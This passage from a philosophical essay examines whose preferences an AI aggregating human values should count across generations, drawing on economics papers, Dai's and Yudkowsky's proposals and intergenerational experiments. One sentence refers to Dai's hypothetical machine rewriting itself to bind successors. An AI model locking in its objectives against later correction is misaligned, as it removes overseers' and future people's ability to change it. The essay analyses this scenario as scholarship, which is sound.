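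The same thing happens when economists treat each period as a separate generation. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes a known result that, under mild assumptions, full consistency amounts to a "first period dictatorship", in which the first period's preferences settle everything afterwards. Letting an impartial person who considers all the generations make the first decision can soften this. But that person would be applying something like the all-persons rule, and the generations would no longer be deciding in turn.

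Supporters of the moving base can instead give up consistency. When a person keeps abandoning her own plans, we criticise her because she made the plans and she suffers when she drops them. When C clears a forest that A protected, nobody has reversed their own decision. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) reports a similar view from the economist Takashi Hayashi, that we need not demand consistency over time where the group's ranking does not depend on its history. Millner and Heal also allow that an unchanging rule may describe choices between generations better than their own shifting weights do. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, reject a different premise, that the planner should defer whenever everyone in the current generation agrees.

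Giving up consistency causes losses. In the fund example, the planner's change of mind means that A loses 2.34 points and B gains only 1.5, by their valuations today, and the losses may be larger across generations. People won't plant oaks for ships if the next generation is likely to cut them down as saplings. A generation that foresees such reversals also has a reason to bind its successors if it can, for the same reason that Dai's machine rewrote itself. The moving base therefore needs a safeguard against the people currently in charge. Jefferson wanted the French to put one in their new constitution by declaring that nobody could validly contract a debt for more than nineteen years. On his own argument, that clause would have expired after nineteen years along with the rest of the constitution. Even if the clause only stated a law of nature, as he could have replied, that law would not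 stop a government from borrowing.

### No moment of handover

Jefferson's nineteen-year limit also treats generations as separate, although they overlap. A girl who is ten when a law passes will come of age eleven years later and then spend eight years under a law she never voted on. If the law lapses sooner, older people lose the benefit of plans they made while they had a majority. The economist John Quiggin relied on the same overlap in an argument about discounting on Crooked Timber, and concluded that nobody can draw a coherent line between current and future generations. Many of today's children will be alive in 2100. One reader replied that his grandmother was still living and that his daughter would reach the grandmother's current age in 2099.

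The moving base needs no such line, because it counts whoever is alive at each decision. But a generation's turn may then end well before its members die. In the forest example, the machine clears the forest as soon as E is born, while A and B are still living beside it. If it waited for A and B to die, C, D and E might be old before their wishes had any effect.

Overlap also undermines Jefferson's comparison with independent nations. A teaches C to read and C may look after A in old age, whereas France and Genoa do not bring up each other's children. A and C can also bargain during the decades they share, and C can object to A in person. Burke had noticed the same continuity, describing society as a permanent body made of passing parts, which as a whole is never old, middle-aged or young. He took this as a reason to keep inherited institutions, while Quiggin takes it as a reason to give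 later people equal weight. Both conclusions need a further premise, because overlap alone does not determine how much power each generation should have.

Bargaining between people whose lives overlap does little for people born later. A and C may agree to use up something that C's grandchildren would have needed, and those grandchildren will meet C only after the deal is made.

### Keeping options open

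A more recent version of the view asks each generation to avoid decisions that later ones cannot undo. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what is worth aiming for before doing anything irreversible. People would do this thinking themselves, and those born during the reflection could join in, whereas Yudkowsky's machine would predict what people would conclude if they thought for longer.

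The essay *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* argues for the same restraint by comparing an architect, who fixes a structure for those who come later, with a gardener, who tends the soil without knowing what will bloom. If people in the nineteenth century had been able to make their values permanent, we might still live with their colonial hierarchies and their rules about what women may do. The essay warns that locking in a future today would also take choices away from later people, even if done with good intentions.

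The forest example shows why this policy can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks. If A and B keep the trees, C can still clear them, but if they clear the land and the soil washes away, C cannot have a forest. Suppose that A and B do not know whether their successors will prefer forest or open land. Each successor scores what she prefers at 9 and the alternative at 2, and the effort of clearing the forest later would take one point off her score. Keeping the forest then gives her 9 if she prefers forest and 8 if she prefers open land, while clearing it now gives her 2 or 9, respectively. Keeping it gives the successors a higher expected score as long as the chance that they will prefer open land is below 87.5 percent. Unlike an architect, A and B do not need to guess their successors' tastes correctly.

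One objection is that keeping options open is itself a preference of people alive now, which they impose on everyone later. This is partly right, because a long reflection would need someone to decide which proposals are too dangerous to try. Waiting is also worse for people who would have benefited from an earlier decision but die before anyone makes it.

The difficulty is greatest when a later generation wants to give up its own options. The essay describes descendants who think the best life is to lie in a pod and share a simulated world with an artificial companion, and it raises the question of whether preventing this would be meddling. If they enter the pods permanently and have their children there, the children will have no choice. Deferring to the parents would therefore deny their children the same freedom, so a rule that protects every generation's freedom has to stop the parents.

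The rule can still be fairer than the fixed base, because it does not favour a particular date. A and B may not deny C the power to decide about the forest, and C may not deny it to her successors. Each generation gives up only the power to make its choice permanent, and it benefits because its predecessors did the same. The fixed base lets one generation keep that power and denies it to all the others. C might reasonably complain about either arrangement, but A and B could answer a complaint about the rule by pointing out that they had accepted the same limit.

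Some decisions cannot wait, however. A and B cannot leave C to decide whether she should exist. They cannot bring her up without influencing what she likes, and if they put off having children for too long, they will have no successors to keep options open for. Doing nothing may also be irreversible, as when a species dies out because nobody acted to save it. Any long postponement would need institutions strong enough to stop people from acting early, and whether such institutions could last depends partly on whether anyone can control the far future at all.

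The moving base by itself gives A and B no reason to accept the limit. While they are the only people alive, the machine counts only their scores. If they would enjoy open land more than forest, it will clear the forest, even if no tree can ever grow there again. They would leave the decision to C only if they cared what happened to her or believed they already had an obligation to consider her wishes.

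## Whether altruism today already covers future people

As wedrifid pointed out in a comment on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, the altruism of people alive now can extend to future agents. If A, who is alive now, wants C, a future agent, to have a good life, a machine that serves A will look after C even though its formula doesn't include C.

Kutta and jimmy concluded that C needs no further weight. Their argument is hard to rebut, because anyone who objects that C deserves more weight is alive, so the machine already counts her wish for C to do well.

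But the protester thinks C should count as much as anyone alive, and the machine records this as only one person's wish among eight billion, to be weighed against other people's wishes for timber. Likewise, in an electorate of men, a man who thinks women should have an equal say can cast only his own vote on their behalf.

wedrifid also conceded that the protection is a matter of luck. "Lucky them, assuming these arbitrary agents get their way", the comment runs, about the future people whom present people happen to care about. If A and B had been indifferent to C, the same rule would have given her nothing. Another commenter agreed that concern for future individuals would be part of present people's preferences, but thought people's near-sightedness was bad news, and hoped the machine would work from wiser versions of us.

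Someone also has to find out how much people care about future generations. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) observes that nobody can ask the unborn for their preferences, but economists could ask people alive now what they think is fair between generations. In practice, researchers choose the discount rate themselves. An official who applies such a rate in the name of present preferences may therefore be using a number that was never based on any measurement of the altruism wedrifid was relying on.

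### Half as much for each generation

Suppose each generation cares half as much about the next one as about itself. Call the people alive now generation 0. Each generation's score for a history is how well that history meets its wishes for its own lives, plus half of the next generation's score. Since generation 1's score includes half of generation 2's, generation 0 gives generation 2 a weight of a quarter. If the machine counts only generation 0's preferences, generation t therefore has a weight of 0.5 to the power t. For the tenth generation, about 250 years from now, this is 1/1024.

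If the machine instead adds up every generation's score, it counts what the tenth generation wants for itself eleven times, with a weight of 1 from the tenth generation, 1/2 from the ninth, 1/4 from the eighth, and so on back to 1/1024 from generation 0. These weights total 2 − 1/1024, and for generation t the total is 2 − 0.5^t. The machine could also add up only what each generation wants for its own lives, which would give every generation a weight of 1.

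| Generation | Present people's preferences only | Everyone's preferences, with altruism | Everyone's preferences, without altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 1.969 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.999 | 1 |

The people in this example care about their children and would give up one point of their own to bring them a little more than two. But suppose a plan would give generation 0 one point and cost the tenth generation 1,000. Generation 0 values that loss at 1,000/1,024, slightly less than one point, so it accepts the plan. Every later generation up to the tenth would reject it, and the ninth would value the loss at 500 points. However long humanity lasts, the weights of all later generations add up to no more than 1, so generation 0 gives them together no more weight than it gives itself.

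The example rests on the optimistic assumption that people care about whatever their children care about. If each generation cared only about its children's own lives, generation 1 would still have a weight of one half, but all later generations would have none.

Later generations get more weight when each generation cares more about the next, but distant ones get much weight only if that concern is almost equal to each generation's concern for itself. If each generation cares 90 percent as much about the next as about itself, the tenth generation from now has a weight of 0.35. At 99 percent, the tenth has a weight of 0.90, but the hundredth has only 0.37. At 100 percent, every generation has a weight of 1 under a rule that counts only present people, the same as when the machine counts everyone directly and leaves altruism out.

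Altruism may also help a society stay consistent over time. In *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, Billot and Qu (2022) study societies whose members differ in patience and tastes. They prove that what they call perfect altruism, combined with an adapted form of unanimity, is the key condition for this consistency.

A minority of impartial people could have a large effect. If 10 percent of the people alive cared equally about every generation and the rest followed the half-weight pattern, the tenth generation's average weight would be about 0.1, a hundred times what it was. The machine would then reject the plan that takes 1,000 points from the tenth generation. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) review ways of combining conflicting views about what we owe the future. They find that the promising approaches all imply very low discount rates for the long run, at least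 where the payoffs are certain.

How much the minority can achieve depends on how the machine weighs people's preferences against each other. If it adds up everyone's scores without adjusting them, someone who cares fully about a thousand generations has far more at stake, and so far more influence, than someone who cares only about herself. If it gives everyone the same total influence, the impartial person has to divide hers among a thousand generations, so each gets very little.

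### Counting the same concern twice

The third column of the table gives later generations nearly twice the weight of generation 0, which nobody designing a fair rule would aim for. This is the same double counting that occurred when the machine added C's own score to A's concern for her, repeated in each generation.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that utilitarianism fails to count everyone equally, as it is meant to, when it includes people's preferences about what others should have. He called these external preferences and distinguished them from personal preferences, which are about what one will enjoy oneself. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer then benefits from her admirers' preferences as well as her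 own, while the theatregoers, whom nobody admires, have only their own. The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, later adopted the distinction and proposed leaving external preferences out.

Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* argues that altruism is not disguised selfishness. Parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, and though the parents may enjoy helping, this is secondary. A sum that includes C should leave out A's wish for C's happiness because it already counts C's happiness. If A also enjoys seeing C happy, that enjoyment is part of A's own life, so the sum can include it without counting C twice.

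Some economists apply the same reasoning to generations. Feng and Ke cite Peter Hammond, James Mirrlees and Robin Boadway as arguing that a planner should exclude people's altruistic concern for later generations when adding up preferences.

Double counting is a good reason not to count both A's altruism towards C and C herself, but it does not show which to leave out. If a designer counts C and leaves out A's altruism, each generation gets a weight of 1 however much its ancestors cared about it. If the designer instead keeps A's altruism and leaves out C, C's weight depends on how many people care about her and how strongly. A community with devoted ancestors would then count for more than one whose ancestors died young or thought little about posterity, just as Dworkin's swimmers had an advantage over the theatregoers.

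Someone who wants to count only present people cannot accept Dworkin's principle in full. Excluding external preferences, as it requires, would change the weights in the second column to 1 for generation 0 and zero for everyone else. Most of what A could want for the year 3000 would also no longer count, including her wish that the forest outlive her, unless she wants that in some way for the sake of her own life. Once the people in the base had died, hardly any preferences would be left to guide the machine. wedrifid's reply works only if preferences about other people count.

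### Adding direct weight to altruism

Many economists who give later generations direct weight also count the weight those generations get through altruism, and so recommend more patience than people show themselves. In the half-weight example, suppose a planner gives generation 1 a direct weight of 0.1, generation 2 a direct weight of 0.06, and each generation after that 60 percent of the direct weight of the one before. Generation 1 then gets 0.5 through its parents' concern and 0.1 directly, for a total of 0.6. Generation 2 gets 0.25 through its grandparents' concern, 0.05 through the direct weight on its parents and 0.06 directly, for a total of 0.36. Each generation's total weight is 60 percent of the previous generation's, instead of half. The tenth generation's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.006.

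Giving future generations even a small direct weight can change the outcome greatly. *Inequality and social discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007) models families in which each generation cares about the next. People sometimes have a greater need to spend, but only they know when. To discourage false claims, a planner who lets a family spend more now has to give it less later, and part of this reduction falls on descendants. If the planner cares only about the first generation, the best plan lets these differences build up across generations, so inequality grows without limit and everyone's consumption eventually approaches zero. If the planner also gives later generations some direct weight, even one that shrinks towards zero with distance, consumption tends to return towards the average and inequality stabilises. The result depends on needs being private, so it does not describe every society,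 but it shows that the best plan for an altruistic first generation can still impoverish its descendants.

Feng and Ke consider what happens when people differ. In their model everyone lives for one period and has one child, who inherits the parent's tastes and patience. People care about later generations' consumption, but less the more distant the generation. The planner must apply a constant discount factor, so that its plans never reverse, and give every person in every generation positive weight.

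Jackson and Yariv's dictator appears when such a planner must also agree with every unanimous preference of the current generation, a requirement that Feng and Ke call current-generation Pareto. They replace it with intergenerational Pareto, under which the planner has to agree only when everyone alive now and in the future agrees. Suppose all the people alive now are extremely selfish and want to use up the environment. The planner must let them under current-generation Pareto, but may refuse under intergenerational Pareto because later generations object. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem implies that a planner satisfies intergenerational Pareto exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the scores of all present and future people. This is close to Dai's all-persons rule, but it adds weights and leaves out the dead.

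Feng and Ke then show that the planner must generally be more patient than the most patient person. Suppose that A cares 90 percent as much about the next generation as about her own, and B's figure is 50 percent. A and B have different tastes, and the planner gives each taste a weight of 0.5 when judging what a generation has. If the planner's discount factor is 0.8, each taste should get a weight of 0.4 for the next generation. But A's concern for the next generation already gives her taste a weight of 0.45 (half of 0.9). To bring this down to 0.4, the planner would have to give A's child a weight of −0.05, which means counting the child's frustration as a good thing.

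With a factor of 0.95, each taste needs a total weight of 0.475. A's concern for their child supplies 0.45 and B's supplies 0.25, so the planner makes up the difference by giving A's child a direct weight of 0.025 and B's child 0.225, nine times as much. Both children get a positive direct weight only if the factor is above 0.9.

If A and B had identical tastes, only the total would matter, so the planner could give nearly all the weight to B and his descendants and use any discount factor above 0.5. Feng and Ke think identical tastes are unrealistic, and if tastes differ even slightly, the planner must be more patient than the most patient person, not just the least patient. If several people share each taste, the planner must be more patient than the least patient person in every group. If people's patience changes with distance in time, the planner's patience is compared with how they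 discount the very long run, and a planner who is too impatient breaks the requirement only if the time horizon is long enough. Feng and Ke conclude that the theorem supports a discount rate near zero, like the one Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of the economics of climate change.

Feng and Ke assume that later generations should count, so their theorem does not show that they should. Someone who would count only present people rejects that assumption. The minimum level of patience also depends on counting people's altruistic preferences. A planner that counted only what people want for their own lives could still satisfy intergenerational Pareto with weights that fall steeply for later generations, as long as every weight was positive. One unusually patient person with distinct tastes can also raise the minimum for everybody.

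In their main model, Feng and Ke assume that children inherit their parents' tastes, which removes the conflict in the forest example. Somebody with A's love of forests will always be alive to enjoy what A preserved, and C, who prefers open land, is not represented. They say that they can relax this assumption.

A similar argument applies to one person at different ages. *The Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy 2000) starts from the observation that people discount the past as well as the future. Most people would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than have to do it this evening, and a thirty-year-old wouldn't care more about an apple she ate at three than about one she could eat today. Suppose she gives next year half the weight of this year. When that year comes, she will still agree with this weighting only if she gives the past year twice the weight of the present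 one. Because she discounts the past, she will give it less than that and wish she had saved more.

Economists who maximise only her current preferences therefore accept what Caplin and Leahy call a "dictatorship of the present". If her later self cares nothing about the past, adding both selves' scores gives this year a weight of 1 and next year 1.5, as with generations 0 and 1 in the table. If her later self values the past half as much as her own present, both years get a weight of 1.5. Later generations' advantage in the table likewise comes partly from assuming that people care about their descendants but not their ancestors.

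More concern for later people does not always call for a lower discount rate on public projects. Caplin and Leahy (2023), in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*, argue that a government can often help later people more cheaply by moving money between people alive at the same time. Suppose that over 30 years an ordinary investment turns 100 dollars into 300, and a public project turns 100 into 200. Instead of taxing a young woman 100 dollars for the project, the government can let her invest the money, then tax her 200 when she is old and give it to people who are young at that time. They receive as much as the project would have provided, and she keeps the remaining 100. The argument holds even if she is altruistic.

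The transfer depends on later governments carrying it out, and Caplin and Leahy leave political feasibility aside. It also works only for things money can replace. If A and B clear the forest and the soil washes away, no transfer to C will bring the soil back.

### Wanting others to do well, or to get what they want

In the half-weight example, caring about C meant giving weight to what C wants. But people can also care about someone by wanting what they themselves think is good for her. Harsanyi repeats a story about Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. Two friends could have cared about him equally and still disagreed about the drug, with one wanting him to take it so that he would suffer less and the other putting it away because he didn't want it.

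This difference can lead altruists to harm the people they mean to help. Suppose A and B would each gain a little from selling the timber, so for their own lives they score keeping the forest at 5 and clearing it at 7. They also believe that people live best among trees, so they score each successor's life at 8 beside the forest and 3 on open land. The successors, C, D and E, will themselves score keeping the forest at 2 and clearing it at 9.

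| A's score, and B's | Keep the forest | Clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Caring only about their own lives | 5 | 7 |
| Adding how well successors do by A and B's standards | 29 | 16 |
| Adding what the successors want | 11 | 34 |

If A and B are selfish, the machine clears the forest, and C, D and E happen to get what they want. If A and B care about their successors as much as about themselves, but judge their successors' lives by their own standards, the machine keeps the forest. The successors then lose because A and B give their lives full weight, and greater concern of this kind would make A and B more determined to keep the forest. Similarly, a devout founder who loves her great-grandchildren may want to make it impossible for them to leave the faith, because she thinks their souls depend on staying.

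People once used the argument from altruism against votes for women. James Mill, a utilitarian, wrote in 1820 that nearly all women could go without the vote because their interests were included in those of their fathers or husbands. William Thompson, working with Anna Wheeler, replied in an 1825 book that many women had neither, and that husbands and wives did not always want the same thing. Most husbands presumably cared about their wives, but they also had views about how a wife should live, and they voted accordingly. The unborn cannot be given the vote, as Thompson and Wheeler wanted for women, but a machine that could predict C's preferences could count those preferences.

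Other preferences about the future have little to do with the welfare of later people. Caplin and Leahy's 2023 review suggests that the desire for legacy, a wish to be remembered after death, may explain why alumni pay for university buildings. Such a donor wants later students to see her name on a building, though those students might have preferred scholarships.

The two kinds of altruism usually agree about basic needs, since hardly anyone, by any standard, wants C to have radiation sickness or too little to eat. Strong concern of either kind would therefore protect later people from many catastrophes. The two kinds conflict more over religion, family life, landscape and which kinds of mind should exist, and a group settling the very long run would have to decide these matters. Extrapolating C's preferences would correct her factual mistakes, but it might not lead her to adopt A and B's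 standards.

Wanting C to get what she wants raises a separate problem when A can influence who C will be. A commenter, MugaSofer, remarked that people would presumably not value creating minds with different preferences if they then had to value those preferences. If A loves the forest and intends to defer to her successors, she will lose the forest if they dislike it. She therefore has a reason to bring them up to love it, or not to have them. Her deference protects whoever comes to exist, but it doesn't stop her from influencing who that is and what they like.

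A rule that counts only present people's preferences gives the same result as one that counts everyone's directly only if present people are fully impartial and want later people to get what those people want. If A and B are like this, they have no reason to object to counting C directly, provided the machine leaves out their altruism to avoid counting her twice. The choice of rule matters when A and B do not meet these conditions, either because their concern fades with distance or because they want C to live as they think best. A designer who does not know how altruistic the people alive at T0 will be can protect C in both cases by counting her directly. jimmy would answer that this gives C more than people alive now want her to have. He would be right in those cases, which is why their altruism cannot replace C's own preferences.

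## How much people alive now care about later generations

If only present people's preferences count, C gets as much protection as A and B want to give her. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure how much real people would give later generations. Some asked the public to choose between saving lives now and saving lives later. Others gave people money and measured how much they left for the strangers who came after them.

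### Lives now and lives later

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney reported telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households. A typical question described two equally expensive government programmes against pollution, one of which would save 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question made the rejected programme more attractive. The economists estimated from the answers how many later lives the median respondent treated as equal to one life today. The number was 2.3 for lives saved in five years, 3 in ten years, 6 in 25 years, 11 in 50 years and about 44 in a hundred years.

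Assuming a generation lasts 25 years, the median respondent gave the next generation a weight of one sixth, much less than the half in the earlier example of declining concern. But people disagreed widely. When choosing between saving 100 lives today and 7,000 lives in a century, 47 percent chose the 100. About 10 percent preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people, and some explained that they felt responsible for future generations.

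The reasons people gave make the figures harder to interpret. In the Washington area, 32 percent of those who always chose the present programme said that one should live day by day, but 31 percent said that technology would find other ways to save later people, and 15 percent said that the future was uncertain. The last two reasons are beliefs about what will happen. Someone who expects doctors to be able to cure these cancers in fifty years may care about people living then as much as anyone does and still choose to save lives today. Cropper and colleagues recognised that people who mentioned technology might not have been answering the intended question. A machine working from extrapolated preferences would correct such beliefs if they were false, so it would not simply adopt the ratio of 44 to 1.

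Respondents with children under 18 at home favoured the present more strongly than others did over time spans of 25 years or more, perhaps because they wanted to protect their children while they were still young.

People show much more concern for later generations when asked in other ways. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes a study published in 2003 in which Shane Frederick asked American voters and students to choose between two programmes. One would save 300 lives in the respondent's own generation and none later. The other would save 100 in that generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. Eighty percent chose the second. Frederick tried several kinds of question on 401 people, and the answers to many of these questions showed no preference for people alive now. He concluded that the wording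 matters because it can affect whether people think of considerations such as uncertainty.

Frederick's result does not show that 80 percent of people weigh all three generations equally. Someone who added up lives with equal weights would be indifferent, since both programmes save 300. With weights of 1, a half and a quarter, the first programme would score 300 and the second 175. The people who chose the second programme therefore probably disliked leaving two generations with nothing, which is compatible with caring somewhat more about their own. His question mostly tests attitudes to dividing lives saved unevenly between generations, whereas the American life-saving surveys measured how people trade present lives against future ones. A designer programming present people's altruism into a machine would get different weights from the two methods and have no neutral way of choosing between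 them.

Graham and colleagues asked a representative sample of nearly 10,000 British adults similar questions about health policies that would save lives and, in later months, about protection against floods that would wreck homes and businesses. Each time, people chose among three policies that divided the benefits differently between their own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. Only a minority chose the policy that did most for their own generation. The sample is much better than most in this field, but respondents gave up nothing by answering as they did, and the questions went no further than grandchildren, many of whom are already alive.

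All these surveys measure concern for parts of later people's welfare that nearly everybody wants, such as staying alive and having a dry house. They do not measure whether respondents think later people should get what they want even when their ancestors would think it bad for them.

### Leaving something in the pool

People may sound more generous in a survey than they are when they have to pay. *Cooperating with the future*, a 2014 paper in *Nature* by Hauser, Rand and colleagues, describes an experiment in which groups of five people played for money in a sequence of "generations". They played online (Harvard Gazette, 2014). Each group started with a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80 percent chance of another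 one, so a game would last five generations on average. Later groups could not reward or punish earlier ones.

When players decided individually, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet only 4 of the 18 games that continued to a second generation still had a full pool to pass on. Two pools survived to the third generation and none to the fourth. One greedy player can be enough to exhaust the pool, because if four people take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total of 60 is too much for it to survive.

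The experimenters then had each group vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. With this rule, all 20 pools survived in every generation. Three moderate players could now overrule two greedy ones, and players who feared that others would empty the pool anyway had less reason to take too much themselves. The proportion of players who proposed a fair share rose to 88 percent. Voting still worked fairly well when the experimenters lowered the chance of a next generation to 60 percent, or required groups to leave 70 units instead of 50.

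Voting mostly failed to preserve the pool when it bound only three of the five players. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games by drawing at random from the real decisions, and found that after 15 generations 84 percent of pools survived when the vote bound all five players but only 1.5 percent when it bound three. Across 128 countries, they also found that the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income, inequality and several other differences. That comparison is weaker evidence of altruism, since people alive now also benefit from such policies.

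The experiment gives some support to wedrifid and Kutta. Altruistic people may do little for posterity today because they cannot stop others from undoing their sacrifices, and a machine acting for everyone would prevent that. But the same preferences can protect later people or not, depending on how the machine combines them, and Dai's formulas add up scores instead of taking a vote. Suppose three players each give preserving the pool 2 points more than emptying it, while the other two each give emptying it 5 points more. The players would vote three to two to preserve the pool, but adding their scores would favor emptying it by 10 points to 6.

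Some of the cooperation may be self-interest rather than altruism. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future*, gave some players in a similar game a 50 percent chance of inheriting the pool they left. This increased cooperation, except when the players also heard recordings of people chatting, which the researchers think made the group seem larger. A person who votes to limit warming by 2060 may likewise be protecting her own old age, a motive she cannot have for protecting people in the year 3000.

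These games measure concern for welfare in a simple form, because the players pass on money, which everyone in the next group can be expected to want. The games cannot distinguish a player who wants her successors to do well from one who wants them to have what they prefer. An experiment that could do so would need a next group that wants something the present group thinks is bad for it.

### Speaking for people who are not there

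Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would leave more money for later generations if somebody spoke on those generations' behalf, in *Negotiating with the future*. They put 180 students at a Japanese university into groups of three. Each group had up to ten minutes to choose between Option A, which paid it 3,600 yen, and Option B, which paid 2,700 yen. If a group chose A, both payments fell by 900 yen for the next group. Five groups in each chain chose in turn, and they could see earlier groups' choices on a whiteboard.

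In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow, although her own pay still came out of the present group's money. Groups with a spokesperson chose B 60 percent of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28 percent (7 of 25) for the others. Among the other members of groups with a spokesperson, 54 percent ended up favouring B, compared with 28 percent of people in groups without one. About 30 percent of the spokespeople, however, ended up favouring A.

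Having a spokesperson seemed to help most in groups with few altruistic members. A questionnaire identified students with a general concern for other people's outcomes. Among groups with fewer than three such students, 13 of the 21 with a spokesperson chose B, while none of the 9 without one did.

The experiment was small, and the groups in a chain were not independent, since each knew what its predecessors had done. Among the first groups, which had no predecessors, 5 of 7 chose B with a spokesperson and 1 of 5 did without one. Among the fifth groups, 2 of 7 chose B with a spokesperson and 3 of 5 did without one. These samples are too small to show that the spokesperson's effect wears off, and the effect remained when the researchers allowed for a group's place in the chain. But the experiment also doesn't show that the effect would last for many generations. Kamijo and colleagues add that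 Japanese students may have felt pressure to please the professors who ran the sessions, that participants could see members of later groups in the waiting room, and that one spokesperson among three people is a large share.

Researchers have since tried the method outside the university. In *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations*, Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2017) describe using it with residents of a Japanese municipality. In such exercises, some residents speak for a future generation and others for the present one, and together they work out a plan for their district. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes field experiments in which Shahrier and colleagues used the yen game's basic design with the general public in urban and rural Bangladesh.

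If adding one spokesperson can double the share of groups that leave money for their successors, people alive now may have no fixed level of concern for later generations. *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations* likewise describes such altruism as depending on the situation. This is a serious difficulty for the fixed base, because the preferences the machine records at T0 might depend on whom people had recently been talking to. Yudkowsky's plan handles this better, because it extrapolates what people would want after hearing more arguments, including a spokesperson's.

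Having a spokesperson for later generations brings them closer to counting in their own right, but the spokesperson is a living person who has to guess what they want. That is easy when the only question is money. In a real district, someone speaking for the residents of 2060 has to judge whether they will want the forest, and she may assume they share her tastes.

### Needing successors

Surveys and games set later people's interests against our own, but the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that the two are much harder to separate, because many of our projects depend on there being people after us. He used "afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's death. A scientist working on a disease that nobody will cure for sixty years, or a teacher trying to keep a language in use, might see little point in going on if they learned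 that humanity was about to end.

*Valuing the “Afterlife”* (Hiller, 2023) describes Scheffler's main example, P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become unable to have children. The characters treat this as a catastrophe and lose interest in many ordinary activities, even though nobody dies earlier than usual. By contrast, Scheffler points out that world leaders hold no crisis meetings about the fact that everyone alive today will be dead fairly soon. He concludes that the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love.

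Hiller objects that Scheffler compares one loss with two combined, since in the real world we will die but others will follow us, while in the novel people will die and nobody will follow. Suppose a traveller crosses a desert with no water, only apples and oranges, and either fruit alone would keep her alive. Losing the apples hardly matters while she has the oranges, but then losing the oranges too would kill her. This does not show that the oranges were worth more, because the same would be true if she lost the oranges first. To learn whether we value our successors or our own survival more, we would have to ask whether people would give up having successors in order to live indefinitely. Hiller suspects that many would.

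He also doubts that the novel is mainly about concern for posterity. Its society breaks down partly because people know that no younger generation will look after them in old age, so they hoard goods for themselves.

These objections count against Scheffler's claim that our successors matter more to us than we ourselves do, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that we want successors very much. Anyone who wants them that much has a strong reason to prevent extinction, though it is less clear how far into the future that reason extends. The novel describes humanity ending within one lifetime. A reader who finds that unbearable may be much less troubled by an end in fifty thousand years, although Scheffler has in mind a succession of generations with no set limit.

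This kind of concern also gives little support to later people's own preferences. The scientist needs somebody to finish her work, and B needs somebody to look after the forest. C would clear it, so B would do better with a successor who shared her tastes. Hiller remarks that we would not think it a tragedy if different people lived in the future than otherwise would have, as long as there were as many of them and their lives were as good. People who value successors for the sake of their own projects can go further and prefer successors who will continue those projects.

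### Beyond a century

The Japanese students' six "generations", including a last one that only collected its money, took about 90 minutes to pass through the experiment. *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior* describes a later version of the pool game in which the next group came about seven days afterwards. Such experiments can show whether people will make sacrifices for strangers who cannot repay them, but they provide almost no evidence about whether people would do the same for strangers living a thousand years later.

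The life-saving surveys cover periods of up to a hundred years, and no one can confidently extend their results to the very long run. Cropper and colleagues found that the yearly discount rate fell as the period lengthened, from about 17 percent over five years to just under 4 percent over a century. One of the curves they fitted makes the rate inversely proportional to the length of the period, so that one life today is worth about T^0.8 lives saved T years from now. That is 40 lives at a hundred years, close to the 44 in the survey, and about 250 at a thousand. A constant rate of 3.8 percent gives about 45 lives at a hundred years but roughly 32 quadrillion at a thousand. The constant rate fits the shorter periods badly, but the survey has no data on how concern changes after the first century.

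Other research gives reasons to expect that concern for later generations would be weak. Coleman and DeSteno, in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, found that people feel less distress at others' suffering when it is in the future. *The long term future*, an attitude survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that people agreed more strongly with giving equal weight to strangers in faraway countries than to people who will live far in the future. Its author accepted that the questions may have inflated agreement with both statements, but thought the ranking would hold. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) suggest that distant generations are hard to care about because they are hypothetical strangers whom we will never meet, and we are unsure what would help them.

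The philosopher Stefan Riedener thinks that some of this indifference is justified. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, he imagines a Zen teacher who recommends meditation to her students but privately finds it tedious. Her life is inauthentic because she acts on a value that she does not really appreciate. Riedener argues that we would be in her position if we tried to care as much about people in a million years as about our contemporaries. To appreciate what is good in somebody's life, we need some grasp of what makes it good, and the friendships and pleasures of people that far in the future may be nothing like ours. They might, for example, enjoy performances in which magnets move around the audience. Riedener still thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do.

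If Riedener is right, relying on altruism to protect people in the far future requires a concern that people alive now cannot sincerely have. But his argument is about how a person should live and what she can care about. A machine that could predict C's preferences could give weight to her love of magnets even if nobody alive now saw any value in it.

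## What "should" assumes about having a choice

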